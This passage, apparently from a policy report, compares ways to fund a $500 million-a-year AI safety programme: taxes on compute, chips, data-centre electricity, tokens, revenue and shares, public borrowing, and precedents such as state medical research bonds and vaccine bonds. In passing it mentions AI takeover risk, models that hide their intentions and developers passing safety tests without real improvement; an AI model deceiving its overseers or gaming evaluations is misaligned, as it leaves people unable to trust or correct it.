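Bornstein and Bedi prefer tradable permits, under which a government limits computing and companies buy and sell the right to use it. They want to make AI more efficient, cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. They point out that the leading carbon markets, including those of the EU, China and California, give permits away to discourage companies from leaving. A permit market for compute would pay for safety research only if the government sold the permits, which would bring back the incentive to leave.

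### Chips and capital spending

Governments could tax AI chips rather than their use. Manufacturers know how many chips they sell, customs officers see the imports, and either the manufacturer or the buyer could pay the tax. Bornstein and Bedi put the price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000. If two million chips were sold each year at that price, a $250 tax on each (0.83%) would raise $500 million a year.

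A chip levy would reach companies that run AI on their own machines, which other taxes on AI use can miss. Irwin and colleagues recommend studying an international register of advanced chips to find such companies, and a tax office could use the same register to collect a levy. But a hospital or a weather service that bought the same hardware would also have to pay.

Buyers could avoid a levy on AI chips by installing them in a country without one and using them over the internet. Manufacturers could also design chips that fall outside the legal definition of a taxable chip. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China in 2022, Nvidia produced the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections between chips, which stayed within the limits. Buyers would also pay the levy only once on a chip they use for years, so the income would rise and fall with chip sales.

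A broader version would tax capital spending, which companies report in their accounts. A tax of about 0.07% on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 would cover the programme. But capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses as well as AI data centres, and a company that leased its computing could report much less of it for the same amount of AI.

### Data-centre electricity

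Virginia already taxes the electricity that data centres use. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would owe about $96 million. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the tax into law on 30 June as part of the state budget, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*.

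Utilities already meter the electricity, so they add the tax to the monthly bill. Operators that generate their own power, for example with a private gas plant, must report how much they use and pay the state directly. If several companies share a building, whoever holds the utility account pays. That may be a landlord, in which case the AI developer pays only if the landlord can pass the tax on through the rent. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) advises operators to check their contracts for this reason.

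The state keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the rest, less its administrative costs. Operators would reach that limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 80 billion, they would pay $880 million and get back roughly $280 million, so the effective rate would fall to about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once the limit applies, the tax works much like Ofcom's fee, except that payers split the fixed total based on electricity use instead of revenue.

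A tax of 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour on 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours would raise $500 million. Virginia already charges a higher rate, so one state's tax could pay for the whole illustrative programme.

Virginia's electricity tax is an imprecise tax on AI, though. It applies equally to a data centre that trains frontier models and one that stores photographs, and separating the two uses would be hard when a single building does both. Even heavy chatbot use would add little revenue. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's queries used about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, on which the tax would be about $3.4 million a year.

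Companies could avoid the tax most obviously by moving to another state, and the industry had long used that threat to protect its tax breaks in Virginia, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Democrats in the state's Senate bet that the threat was no longer credible, because other states had begun to consider restrictions on data centres too. They may be right about a tax of 1.1 cents, but Bornstein and Bedi warn that companies would relocate to avoid a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which other researchers have proposed to address carbon emissions.

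### Tokens sold

Developers bill many of their business customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues want governments to add a percentage tax to those bills. They designed the tax to replace revenue that governments could lose if AI displaces workers, and their proposal doesn't include funding for safety research. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without an AI industry could collect it too.

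The developer would owe the tax, and the cloud company that runs its models would check the token count. The cloud company would begin with a black-box audit, comparing the developer's figure with its own logs without looking inside the model. A developer could cheat by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, secretly running a cheaper model than the one it names, or leaving out the hidden tokens that a model generates while it reasons.

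If the auditor could not determine the number of tokens from the logs, it would apply a norm-based tax. It would ignore the developer's figure and charge for the average number of tokens that such a model uses in that language. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil companies. An independent commission would have to update the averages as models change.

The last resort would be a white-box audit, which gives an outside auditor access to the process that generates the text. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this stage would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the other two. Developers also have the most reason to resist this stage, since it could expose trade secrets.

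Much of this checking may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the government needs to know the bill, not the number of tokens. Tax offices already compare sellers' invoices with buyers'. Token counts would matter more for a fixed charge per token. Monthly subscriptions are harder to tax this way because the customer pays the same amount for ten questions or a thousand, and free services have no bill to tax.

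The scheme also depends on the cloud company having no stake in the result. Google, however, develops models and runs them on its own cloud. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to such a company, which would then audit itself.

A company can avoid the token tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Many others would owe nothing because the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment, following the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. But the tax is meant to make up for lost jobs, and a company that replaced its call centre with a chatbot might not have to pay it.

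Irwin and colleagues also consider taxing FLOP instead of tokens. They accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, and they note that the EU's AI Act already uses training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk. Still, they prefer a token tax because they think tokens track economic value more closely. If a developer halved the compute its model needs to write the code for a website, the customer would still receive the same 1,000 tokens and the token tax would stay the same, but a FLOP tax would fall by half. They would also accept a combination of the two taxes.

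Their argument is a good one for a tax that replaces lost income tax, because that tax should depend on how much work AI does. It is weaker for a tax that funds safety research, because a developer could train a dangerous model and use it only inside the company, without selling any tokens. A tax on training compute would still apply to that model.

### Revenue and profit

A revenue tax would be the simplest to calculate. The August figure of $40 billion for OpenAI may already be out of date. In September, Axios reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Adding Anthropic's $65 billion gives about $135 billion, and a tax raising $500 million would take 0.37% of that. These figures are unaudited, so a tax office would use the companies' returns instead.

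The difficult part, as with a fee, is deciding which revenue comes from AI. A software company that adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the price of the whole package has an incentive to attribute the revenue to the other software. Faivre and Cen suggest that the government could tax a product as AI if the company markets it as AI. This would discourage exaggerated advertising, but a company could also avoid the tax by no longer describing its product as AI.

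A revenue tax can also tax the same work twice. If a start-up buys $60 of access to a model and sells its own service for $100, the developer pays tax on $60 and the start-up pays tax on $100. Value-added taxes solve this by letting the start-up deduct the tax it paid to its supplier. Without that deduction, the tax would favor companies that do everything themselves over those that buy from others.

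A profit tax avoids charging companies that lose money, and tax offices already measure profit. Faivre and Cen think a tax on unusually high profits could suit the risks of very large models, because it would fall on the companies that gain most from those models. If those profits came to $20 billion a year, a tax of 2.5% would fund the programme.

However, a fast-growing developer with losses would pay nothing, as with the European Commission's fee. Multinational companies can also reduce their taxable profit by assigning patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and Irwin and colleagues expect AI companies to do the same. Timing is an even greater weakness, because safety research is most useful before developers release their most powerful models, while the profits may come years afterwards, if at all.

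### Shares

A government could instead require AI companies to hand over shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill US Senator Bernie Sanders published in June 2026, would make the largest AI companies give a public fund half their shares in a one-time transfer. The bill calls this an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". That wording may matter in court, because the US Constitution requires "direct" taxes, which can include taxes on property, to be divided among the states by population.

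The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Existing shareholders would bear the cost. If a company paid by issuing new shares to the fund, someone who owned 10% of it would end up with 5%. This one-time loss would be hard to pass on to customers, because it wouldn't make additional tokens more expensive to produce.

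Shares in a company such as Alphabet are also shares in a search engine and an advertising business. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the bill would therefore force companies to split off their AI business within 90 days, with separate owners and directors. The bill also has rules for companies that move their headquarters abroad. A company that refused to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty, which is trivial for companies of this size.

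The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that half of the companies' shares would be worth $7 trillion, which values the companies at $14 trillion. A safety programme would need only a small fraction of those shares. If the government took 0.07% of them, worth about $10 billion, a 5% return would produce $500 million a year indefinitely. A fund that paid out the same amount for ten years and then ran out would need about $3.9 billion, or 0.03% of the shares.

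Those figures assume a reliable 5% return. Fast-growing companies seldom pay that much in dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to meet its bills. Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a laboratory that relied on them for its budget would still have to lay off staff after a crash.

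Owning shares also gives the government a financial interest in the companies it supervises. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who doubts that a regulator with a stake in AI companies could remain neutral. Selling the shares soon after receiving them would reduce this conflict of interest and make the income more predictable, but the public would not benefit if the shares later rose in value.

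### Rates for a $500 million programme

The amounts below are annual, except for the share tax, which the government would collect once. The number of chips, the profit and the token sales are assumptions, with token sales set at half of the $135 billion in revenue.

| Tax base | Assumed size | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 20 runs of 5×10^26 FLOP | $5 per 10^20 FLOP |
| Chips | 2 million at $30,000 | $250 each, or 0.83% |
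| Capital spending | $725 billion | 0.07% |
| Data-centre electricity | 54.5 billion kWh | 0.92 cents per kWh |
| Tokens sold to final consumers | $67.5 billion | 0.74% |
| Revenue | $135 billion | 0.37% |
| Unusually high profits | $20 billion | 2.5% |
| Shares | $14 trillion | 0.07%, once |

All these charges are low enough that the choice between them depends more on administration than on what the industry can afford. A revenue tax is easiest to collect from developers that sell little except AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For large technology groups, a tax on training compute avoids the need to work out how much of a search engine's income comes from AI. It also covers models that a company never sells, but fewer outsiders can verify compute than revenue. A government could use compute to decide which companies owe the tax and revenue to decide how much they owe, as New York does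 when it identifies the developers that must pay for its oversight office.

Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for companies whose models do well on safety tests, but they warn that developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models any safer. If the programme has a fixed budget, these discounts would also raise the rates that other developers pay.

### What current proposals would pay for

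Each of the main current political proposals would or could raise far more than a safety programme needs, but none reserves the money for safety research.

Virginia's tax is the only one in force. It puts up to $600 million a year into the state's general fund, with none reserved for AI safety. Wingfield notes that legislators also kept the long-standing sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment, so the state taxes the electricity that data centres use while still subsidising their machines. Faivre and Cen warn that well-funded companies can weaken an AI tax by lobbying for exemptions and limits. The annual cap, refunds and two-year life of Virginia's tax are limits of this kind, although the industry failed to prevent the tax itself.

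Sanders would first pay the public a dividend. A 5% payout from the $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States. As the fund grew, it could also pay for health care, education and housing. The illustrative programme would cost about a seventh of one per cent of the first year's payout, or around $1.50 from each person's cheque.

His bill deals with safety through control of the companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it considered harmful to the public. With half the votes, the commission might be able to stop a dangerous release, but it would still need someone to tell it which releases are dangerous. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the government would have perverse incentives in the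 boardroom and would slow innovation.

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders published the bill, but Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. In *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, Sanders urged them to tax billionaires' wealth at 5% and send $3,000 to each member of working-class families. Like the bill, this plan puts direct payments first. President Trump can veto either tax.

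Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, part of a broader plan for AI, would collect contributions from technology companies. According to Faivre and Cen, the money would pay for worker support, infrastructure and environmental repair. These uses correspond to the harms that voters are most likely to notice, such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a levy, reportedly of 1.0–1.5%, on the revenue of companies that sell or operate AI models in Europe, including foreign companies. The money would go to a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. In exchange, developers would get protection from legal claims over training on material available online, so they would partly be buying a licence. Raising $500 million would require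 taxable revenue of $50 billion at the 1.0% rate, or about $33 billion at 1.5%.

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI described an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5% of large companies' value each year in shares, along with a tax on land, and distribute the proceeds to adult citizens. Faivre and Cen note that a recent OpenAI policy paper revives the fund. Press reports have also credited Altman with the idea of a 5% government stake. A 5% stake in all the companies in Sanders's estimate would be worth $700 billion. A 5% return on that stake would be 70 times the cost of the safety programme, but Altman's fund would pay that return to citizens.

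Trump has been less specific. On 6 July 2026 he said that technology companies making "tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country", but he didn't say whether it would be compulsory, how large it would be or what it would fund. He told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, "You know what I'm talking about", and then declined to explain (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). R Street worries in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that Sanders's bill could prepare the way for milder forms of public ownership from people like Trump and Altman, and it wants Congress to reject those too.

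## Borrowing now and repaying later

Hardly anyone has proposed public borrowing for AI safety, so the case for it has to come from general public finance. Governments have sold bonds to pay for wars, cancer research and vaccines, and economists have a well-developed theory of when governments should borrow.

A few calls for more safety spending come close to proposing borrowing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a joint public-private venture named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The United States borrowed more than half of what it spent in the Second World War, so the comparison suits debt better than a levy. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) argues for spending on research where politics blocks regulation. A legislature that won't regulate developers may not tax them either, which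 would leave general taxes or borrowing.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to insure against AI disasters, not to fund a public research programme. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and the money then helps to pay for the damage. The bonds might also push developers towards stricter standards.

### Why speed might be worth the interest

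Safety research is most useful if it is done before the systems it is meant for arrive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic model of growth and extinction risk, concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety and must solve the main problems before any AI takeover. Its results depend heavily on how much people dislike risk, but it finds underspending even under its more conservative assumptions. If dangerous systems arrived in five years, a programme that spent $500 million a year for ten years would have used only half its money by then.

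Borrowing also needs no new tax base. The US Treasury sells bonds every week, and it could raise $500 million without defining a frontier developer, counting operations or deciding how much of a search engine's revenue comes from AI. There would also be no charge for developers to avoid by moving their servers abroad. Ofcom, by contrast, had to fund its online safety work from radio spectrum receipts for years before it could send its first invoices.

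Congress still has to appropriate the money if the Treasury borrows it, and CAISI's increase is held up by the lack of an appropriation, not by a lack of lenders. Borrowing also only postpones the choice of tax base, since somebody has to pay the interest.

### Barro's case for smooth taxes

The best-known argument for borrowing to meet temporary costs comes from Robert Barro's *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (1979). Barro assumed that taxes cost the public more than the money they raise, because governments spend money to collect them and people change what they do to avoid them. He also assumed that this extra cost rises faster than the tax rate. If it rises with the square of the rate, for example, taking 10% of national income in a single year creates an extra cost of 100 units, while taking 1% in each of ten years creates one unit a year, or ten in all.

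Barro's government sets its taxes to keep the total damage as low as possible:

minimise Σ Tₜ × f(Tₜ/Yₜ) ÷ (1+r)ᵗ

subject to Σ Tₜ ÷ (1+r)ᵗ = b₀ + Σ Gₜ ÷ (1+r)ᵗ

Here T is tax revenue in year t, Y is national income, G is spending other than interest, b₀ is the existing debt, r is the interest rate and f is the extra cost of each dollar raised. The second line requires taxes to cover all spending and debt eventually. If raising one more dollar did more damage this year than next year, the government could reduce the total damage by moving a dollar of tax to next year. Total damage is therefore lowest when an extra dollar of tax does the same damage every year. That damage depends only on T/Y, so the government should take the same share of income every year. When a war raises spending, the tax rate barely changes and the government borrows the difference.

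For the illustrative programme, the rule means a small tax rise that starts at once. If national income were constant and interest were 4.5%, an extra $178 million a year, raised permanently from the first year, would pay for all ten years of work. An extra $243 million a year would pay for it over thirty years. A plan that raises nothing for ten years and then about $470 million a year for twenty is not smooth at all. If damage rises with the square of the tax rate, that plan prevents only about 6% of the avoidable damage from a tax of $500 million a year over the first ten years, while the thirty-year tax prevents about half.

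The spending also has to be temporary. Setting aside the borrowing that keeps existing debt in line with income, Barro's formula for steadily growing spending is:

share to borrow = (income growth − spending growth) ÷ (interest rate − spending growth)

If income grows by 2% a year after inflation, the interest rate is 3% and spending stays flat, the government should borrow two-thirds of this year's cost. If spending also grows by 2%, it should borrow nothing, because the cost will take the same share of income later. A burst of research that made one generation of AI systems safe would be a temporary expense, like a war, but evaluation recurs with every model. NIST will need the 34 people it wants to hire as much in the eleventh year as in the first.

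Even for a temporary programme, the saving from borrowing would be tiny. $500 million is 0.0016% of US national income, which is roughly $31 trillion. In Barro's model, borrowing helps by avoiding a jump in tax rates, and nobody would change their behaviour over a jump of that size. The argument would matter for a programme costing 1% of national income, or about $310 billion a year. The model also leaves out any transfer of the cost to later generations, which is what many opponents of debt care about most.

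### The bill for the illustrative programme

Suppose the government borrows $500 million at the end of each year for ten years at 4.5%, and borrows the interest as well. It then owes:

$500 million × (1.045¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.045 = $6.14 billion

Equal payments over the next twenty years would clear the debt:

$6.14 billion × 0.045 ÷ (1 − 1.045⁻²⁰) = $472 million a year

Taxpayers would pay about $9.4 billion in total for $5 billion of work. Alternatively, the government could keep replacing each bond with a new one indefinitely, and taxpayers would pay only the interest, $276 million a year.

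Spending the same $5 billion in five years instead of ten would leave a debt of $6.8 billion at the end of the tenth year. Repaying it would cost $524 million a year for twenty years, $52 million a year more than with the slower spending. That is a modest price if the early work prevents a disaster, but a waste if the laboratories can't use the money any faster.

The assumed interest rate is realistic, since ten-year US Treasury yields ranged from about 4% to 4.8% in 2025. At 3.5%, the yearly repayment on the original plan would fall to $413 million, and at 5.5% it would rise to $539 million.

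How heavy those payments are depends on how much the economy has grown by the time they fall due. One way to compare borrowing with a $500 million tax in each of the first ten years is to divide each payment by that year's national income and add up the results. The table shows these totals for debt at 4.5% interest, using growth rates that include inflation.

| Growth of national income | Burden of borrowing compared with taxing at once |
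|---|---|
| 2% a year | 41% heavier |
| 4% a year | 7% heavier |
| 4.5% a year | Equal |
| 6% a year | 18% lighter |
| 10% a year | 50% lighter |
| 30% a year | 93% lighter |

When growth equals the interest rate, income grows as fast as the debt, so delaying repayment doesn't change the size of the debt relative to income. When growth is higher, the debt shrinks relative to income even if the government repays none of it and borrows to cover the interest. With growth of 6%, the ratio of debt to income would halve in about 49 years.

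Long-run forecasts usually put US growth at around 4% including inflation, just below an interest rate of 4.5%, so borrowing would cost slightly more than taxing at once. Faster growth from AI could make borrowing the less costly option. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would roughly close the gap. In a RAND simulation of an economy that embraces AI agents, growth is 3.8 percentage points higher. At 7.8% growth, borrowing would cost about a third less than taxing at once, provided the interest rate stayed at 4.5%.

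### Why lenders may want more

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that interest rates would rise if investors expected AI either to raise global growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and many would like to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save either. With fewer willing lenders in both cases, borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, combines the two effects:

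real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (a × growth)

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and *a* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, *a* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 8%.

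Under this formula, fast growth does not make it cheap to delay repayment. When *a* is 1, the interest rate exceeds growth by impatience plus the chance of extinction, however fast the economy grows. When *a* is 2, the gap widens as growth rises. Extinction risk raises the interest rate because lenders charge for the possibility that nobody will be left to repay them. If the disaster doesn't happen, taxpayers still owe the extra interest.

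Chow and colleagues found, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasters' surveys from 89 countries over 30 years, that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. Growth of 30% a year is far outside the range of those data, so applying the result to it relies on the theory.

A government could still gain by borrowing before investors changed their minds. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument online, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, which they said meant that either powerful AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. An official who believed markets were underestimating it should sell long-term, fixed-rate bonds immediately, so that bondholders would bear the loss when rates rose.

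The illustrative programme could lock in only part of its cost this way, because it borrows in ten yearly instalments. If the government used short-term debt and had to refinance the whole $6.14 billion at 10% when repayment began, it would owe about $720 million a year instead of $472 million. Higher rates on the government's existing debt would be a much bigger worry. Once the Treasury had refinanced $40 trillion, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $400 billion a year, 800 times the programme's annual budget.

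So far, markets have not behaved as the theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On a simple reading, investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

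Andrews and Farboodi can't rule out other explanations. One is that AI improves the government's own finances, which makes its bonds safer. If so, a government borrowing for AI safety would benefit from the technology it was worried about. Another is that wealthy shareholders may save much of what they gain from AI, and so have more to lend.

Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which the gains from AI are unequal. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe debt falls to near zero. Under those conditions, borrowing for the programme would impose only about a quarter of the burden of taxing immediately. Maresca warns against using bond yields to measure what investors expect from AI, which also makes low yields weaker evidence that they expect nothing.

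Other forces push interest rates up. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more*, capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres could grow from $200 billion in 2024 to almost $1 trillion in 2027. This spending competes with government bonds for savings, although it has had little effect on total investment so far. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, tracks the real interest rate that bond prices imply for a five-year period starting in five years. That rate has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, even though it fell by about the same amount in total on 43 days when developers released new models.

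Because the evidence is mixed, a finance ministry shouldn't count on AI to make its debts easy to repay. For a $5 billion programme, though, the uncertainty is bearable. Raising the interest rate from 3.5% to 5.5% would add $126 million to the yearly payment, which would be significant for the laboratory but not for the Treasury.

### States that borrowed for medical research

American states have borrowed on this scale for research before, almost always for medicine.

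| Programme | Bonds | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| California's stem cell institute | $3 billion, then $5.5 billion | Approved in 2004 and 2020 |
| Texas's cancer institute | $3 billion, then $3 billion | Approved in 2007 and 2019 |
| California immunology research | $8.4 billion | Approved in November 2026 |
| California science and health research | $7.5 billion | Vote due in March 2028 |

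California created its stem cell institute, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), when the federal government was restricting research on embryonic stem cells. State analysts expected the first bond, for $3 billion, to cost $6 billion with interest, or about $200 million a year over thirty years. They estimated the cost of the second bond at $7.8 billion.

Lawsuits by opponents kept the state from selling its ordinary bonds for the institute until 2007, three years after the vote. CIRM covered the gap with a loan from the state and short-term notes that philanthropists bought. For AI safety, a three-year delay could cancel most of the advantage of borrowing.

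CIRM has since funded more than 100 clinical trials, including one of a gene therapy that gave working immune systems to children born without them. But royalties had repaid only a small fraction of the first bond by the time voters approved the second. The institute also came to depend on new borrowing. The 2020 vote saved it from closing, according to Capitol Weekly's *23 billion scientific research program proposed in California*, and it will probably have to ask voters again when its remaining $3.6 billion runs low in a few years.

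Texas repays the bonds for its cancer institute from general state revenue and sells at most $300 million of them a year. The institute has awarded more than $3 billion in grants and brought hundreds of researchers to the state. In 2012 its chief scientist, the Nobel laureate Alfred Gilman, resigned in a dispute over a large grant awarded without scientific review. An audit then found that Peloton Therapeutics had received $11 million without proper review, and the state stopped new grants for most of a year. Peloton went on to develop a kidney cancer drug that regulators approved in 2021, but the institute could not have predicted this from an application its reviewers had never assessed.

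When Texas voters approved a $3 billion dementia institute in 2025, they didn't borrow for it. The state had a surplus and used cash.

Repaying Proposition 38, California's latest research bond, will take $500 million to $600 million a year for about twenty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters approve Prop. 38 medical research bond measure* (2026). That is $10 billion to $12 billion in total for $8.4 billion of research. The annual repayments are slightly higher than those on the illustrative programme, so voters in one state have accepted a larger debt than a national AI safety programme of this size would need.

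Half of the money will go to a single institute affiliated with the University of California. Opponents argued that only the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy qualifies. Gary Michelson, the billionaire who wrote the proposition and spent $45 million campaigning for it, co-founded that institute. A developer or wealthy donor could likewise sponsor a safety bond and write its conditions to suit a favoured laboratory.

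Supporters said that the research could pay for itself. The state will collect 10% of any revenue from funded discoveries, according to CBS News' *California voters pass Prop. 38, authorizing state bonds for immunology medical research*. That money will go to the state's general fund until it covers the principal and interest, and any more will fund further immunology research. At 10%, the discoveries would have to bring in $100 billion to $120 billion to repay the bond. Robert Kaplan of Stanford, who helped lead the opposition, thought repayment could take decades. Safety research is even less likely to repay its bonds this way, because a published method for detecting deception earns no royalties.

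The state's other measure, Senate Bill 895, is closer to AI. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, also wrote California's AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?*, the proposed bond fell from $23 billion to $12 billion and then $5 billion, before rising to $7.5 billion after a deal with Governor Newsom. Supporters want to replace federal grants that the Trump administration has cancelled. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and voters will vote on the bond on 7 March 2028.

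The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 895* (2026) makes grants available for staff, equipment and facilities in a list of eligible fields, including wildfire prevention, ocean science and "emerging technologies". The list doesn't mention AI safety, but a university team working on it could apply under "emerging technologies". The team would be competing with cancer researchers who had lost their federal funding, and the bill gives priority to established projects that have lost such funding. The team could not receive any money before 2028.

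### Vaccine bonds

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) is a clear example of governments borrowing to prevent harm sooner. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay fixed amounts, some over twenty years or more. IFFIm, a British charity whose finances the World Bank manages, sells bonds against those pledges and passes the money to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The donors' payments later repay the bondholders.

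IFFIm sold its first bond in 2006 for $1 billion and has raised more than $8 billion since. Gavi used the money for measles campaigns, a polio vaccine stockpile and a combined vaccine against five diseases, among other things. Early doses did more good than the same number given later, because a child vaccinated in 2007 could not catch measles in 2010 and pass it on. An independent evaluation in 2011 estimated that the spending would prevent more than two million deaths.

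IFFIm has to pay interest, and as a precaution it borrows less than the full value of the pledges, because donors may pay less if countries that receive vaccines fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund. Its credit rating also depends on its donors' ratings, and rating agencies downgraded it after they downgraded France and Britain.

Several governments could do the same for AI safety by jointly pledging to pay $470 million a year from the eleventh year. The scheme would suit a country that can't find the money now but is confident it will pay later. The original scheme also appealed to finance ministries because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, decided in 2005 that donors could record each payment as spending when they made it, which kept the borrowing out of their public debt figures.

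Gavi, however, could buy vaccines that manufacturers already knew how to make, such as measles vaccine, so more money bought more doses. No tested method yet exists for controlling an AI system more capable than its makers, and researchers may need years to find one whatever the budget. Borrowing to spend early therefore suits the parts of a safety programme that money can buy today, such as computing, secure buildings and evaluations of existing models.

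### New York's capital money

New York has put public capital into a centre for this kind of work, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the centre in January 2026, and the university intends it to study the safety, security and transparency of AI models. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes a $25 million "research capital investment" from the state university system, alongside a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP. Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) credits the $25 million to the governor and legislature.

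The state also gave a $250 million capital grant to Empire AI, the research computing consortium that the RAISE Act exempts. The Central New York Business Journal lists another $25 million over ten years from the state university system and more than $125 million from member institutions and private partners. Empire AI's computers are in Buffalo and are used for research in biology and materials science as well as AI.

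Neither grant is established evidence of borrowing for AI safety, because none of these accounts names bonds as the source. The word "capital" means that New York could probably have borrowed the money, but it doesn't show that the state did. Public authorities in New York often sell bonds to pay for capital projects and repay them from the state's income tax. But the state can also pay in cash, or pay in cash first and reimburse itself from a bond sale later.

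### Machines, research and salaries

Most American states must balance their operating budgets, which pay for salaries and other running costs, but can borrow for capital projects. Britain's government has a similar aim, often called a golden rule. It plans to cover day-to-day spending from revenue by 2029/30 and to borrow only for investment. The US federal government has no such rule and borrows for salaries as well as buildings.

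These rules rest on the idea that people should pay for things while they use them. A laboratory building will serve researchers for decades, so later taxpayers can fairly pay part of its cost. An evaluator's salary pays for a report that may be out of date within months. If a state borrowed the money for that salary and repaid it over twenty years, it would still be paying for the report long after the report had stopped being useful, and would need to borrow again for the next one.

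International accounting standards have treated research and development as investment since 2008, because knowledge can stay useful for years. A government that follows them can count a research grant as capital spending even if the university spends most of it on wages. DSIT's budget suggests that Britain does this. DSIT also pays for AISI from its research budget, so some British evaluators' salaries may already count as investment. If they did the same tests at a regulator, their salaries would probably count as running costs.

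Legislatures can make exceptions to borrowing limits. California's constitution lets voters approve debt for a stated purpose, so SB 895 could use borrowed money to pay for research staff. In 2025 Germany exempted defence spending above 1% of national income from its borrowing limit, and it counted spending on the intelligence services and the protection of information systems as part of that category. Spending on a German institute that tested AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities, including its salaries, might qualify.

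The usual distinction also fits AI equipment badly. Companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so a twenty-year bond would outlast the chips it bought by more than a decade. A method for testing whether a model hides its intentions might stay useful longer than the machines used to develop it. A cautious government would finance computers with five-year bonds, so its yearly payments would be higher than in the illustrative programme.

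Suppose $100 million of the programme's annual $500 million paid for equipment and $200 million for research grants. A government with a golden rule could borrow for the equipment and, if it counted research as investment, for the grants. The remaining $200 million, for evaluation and enforcement, would still have to come from a tax or fee every year.

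## Funding by the industry itself, and the independence of the overseer

The largest AI developers have offered to pay for evaluators. They have plenty of money and could provide it without a new tax or bond sale. Developers will also pay for oversight in New York, but there the state sets the amount and can enforce payment. If developers fund an overseer by agreement among themselves, they may also decide how much it gets, whom it hires and whether it continues.

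### Hassabis's standards body

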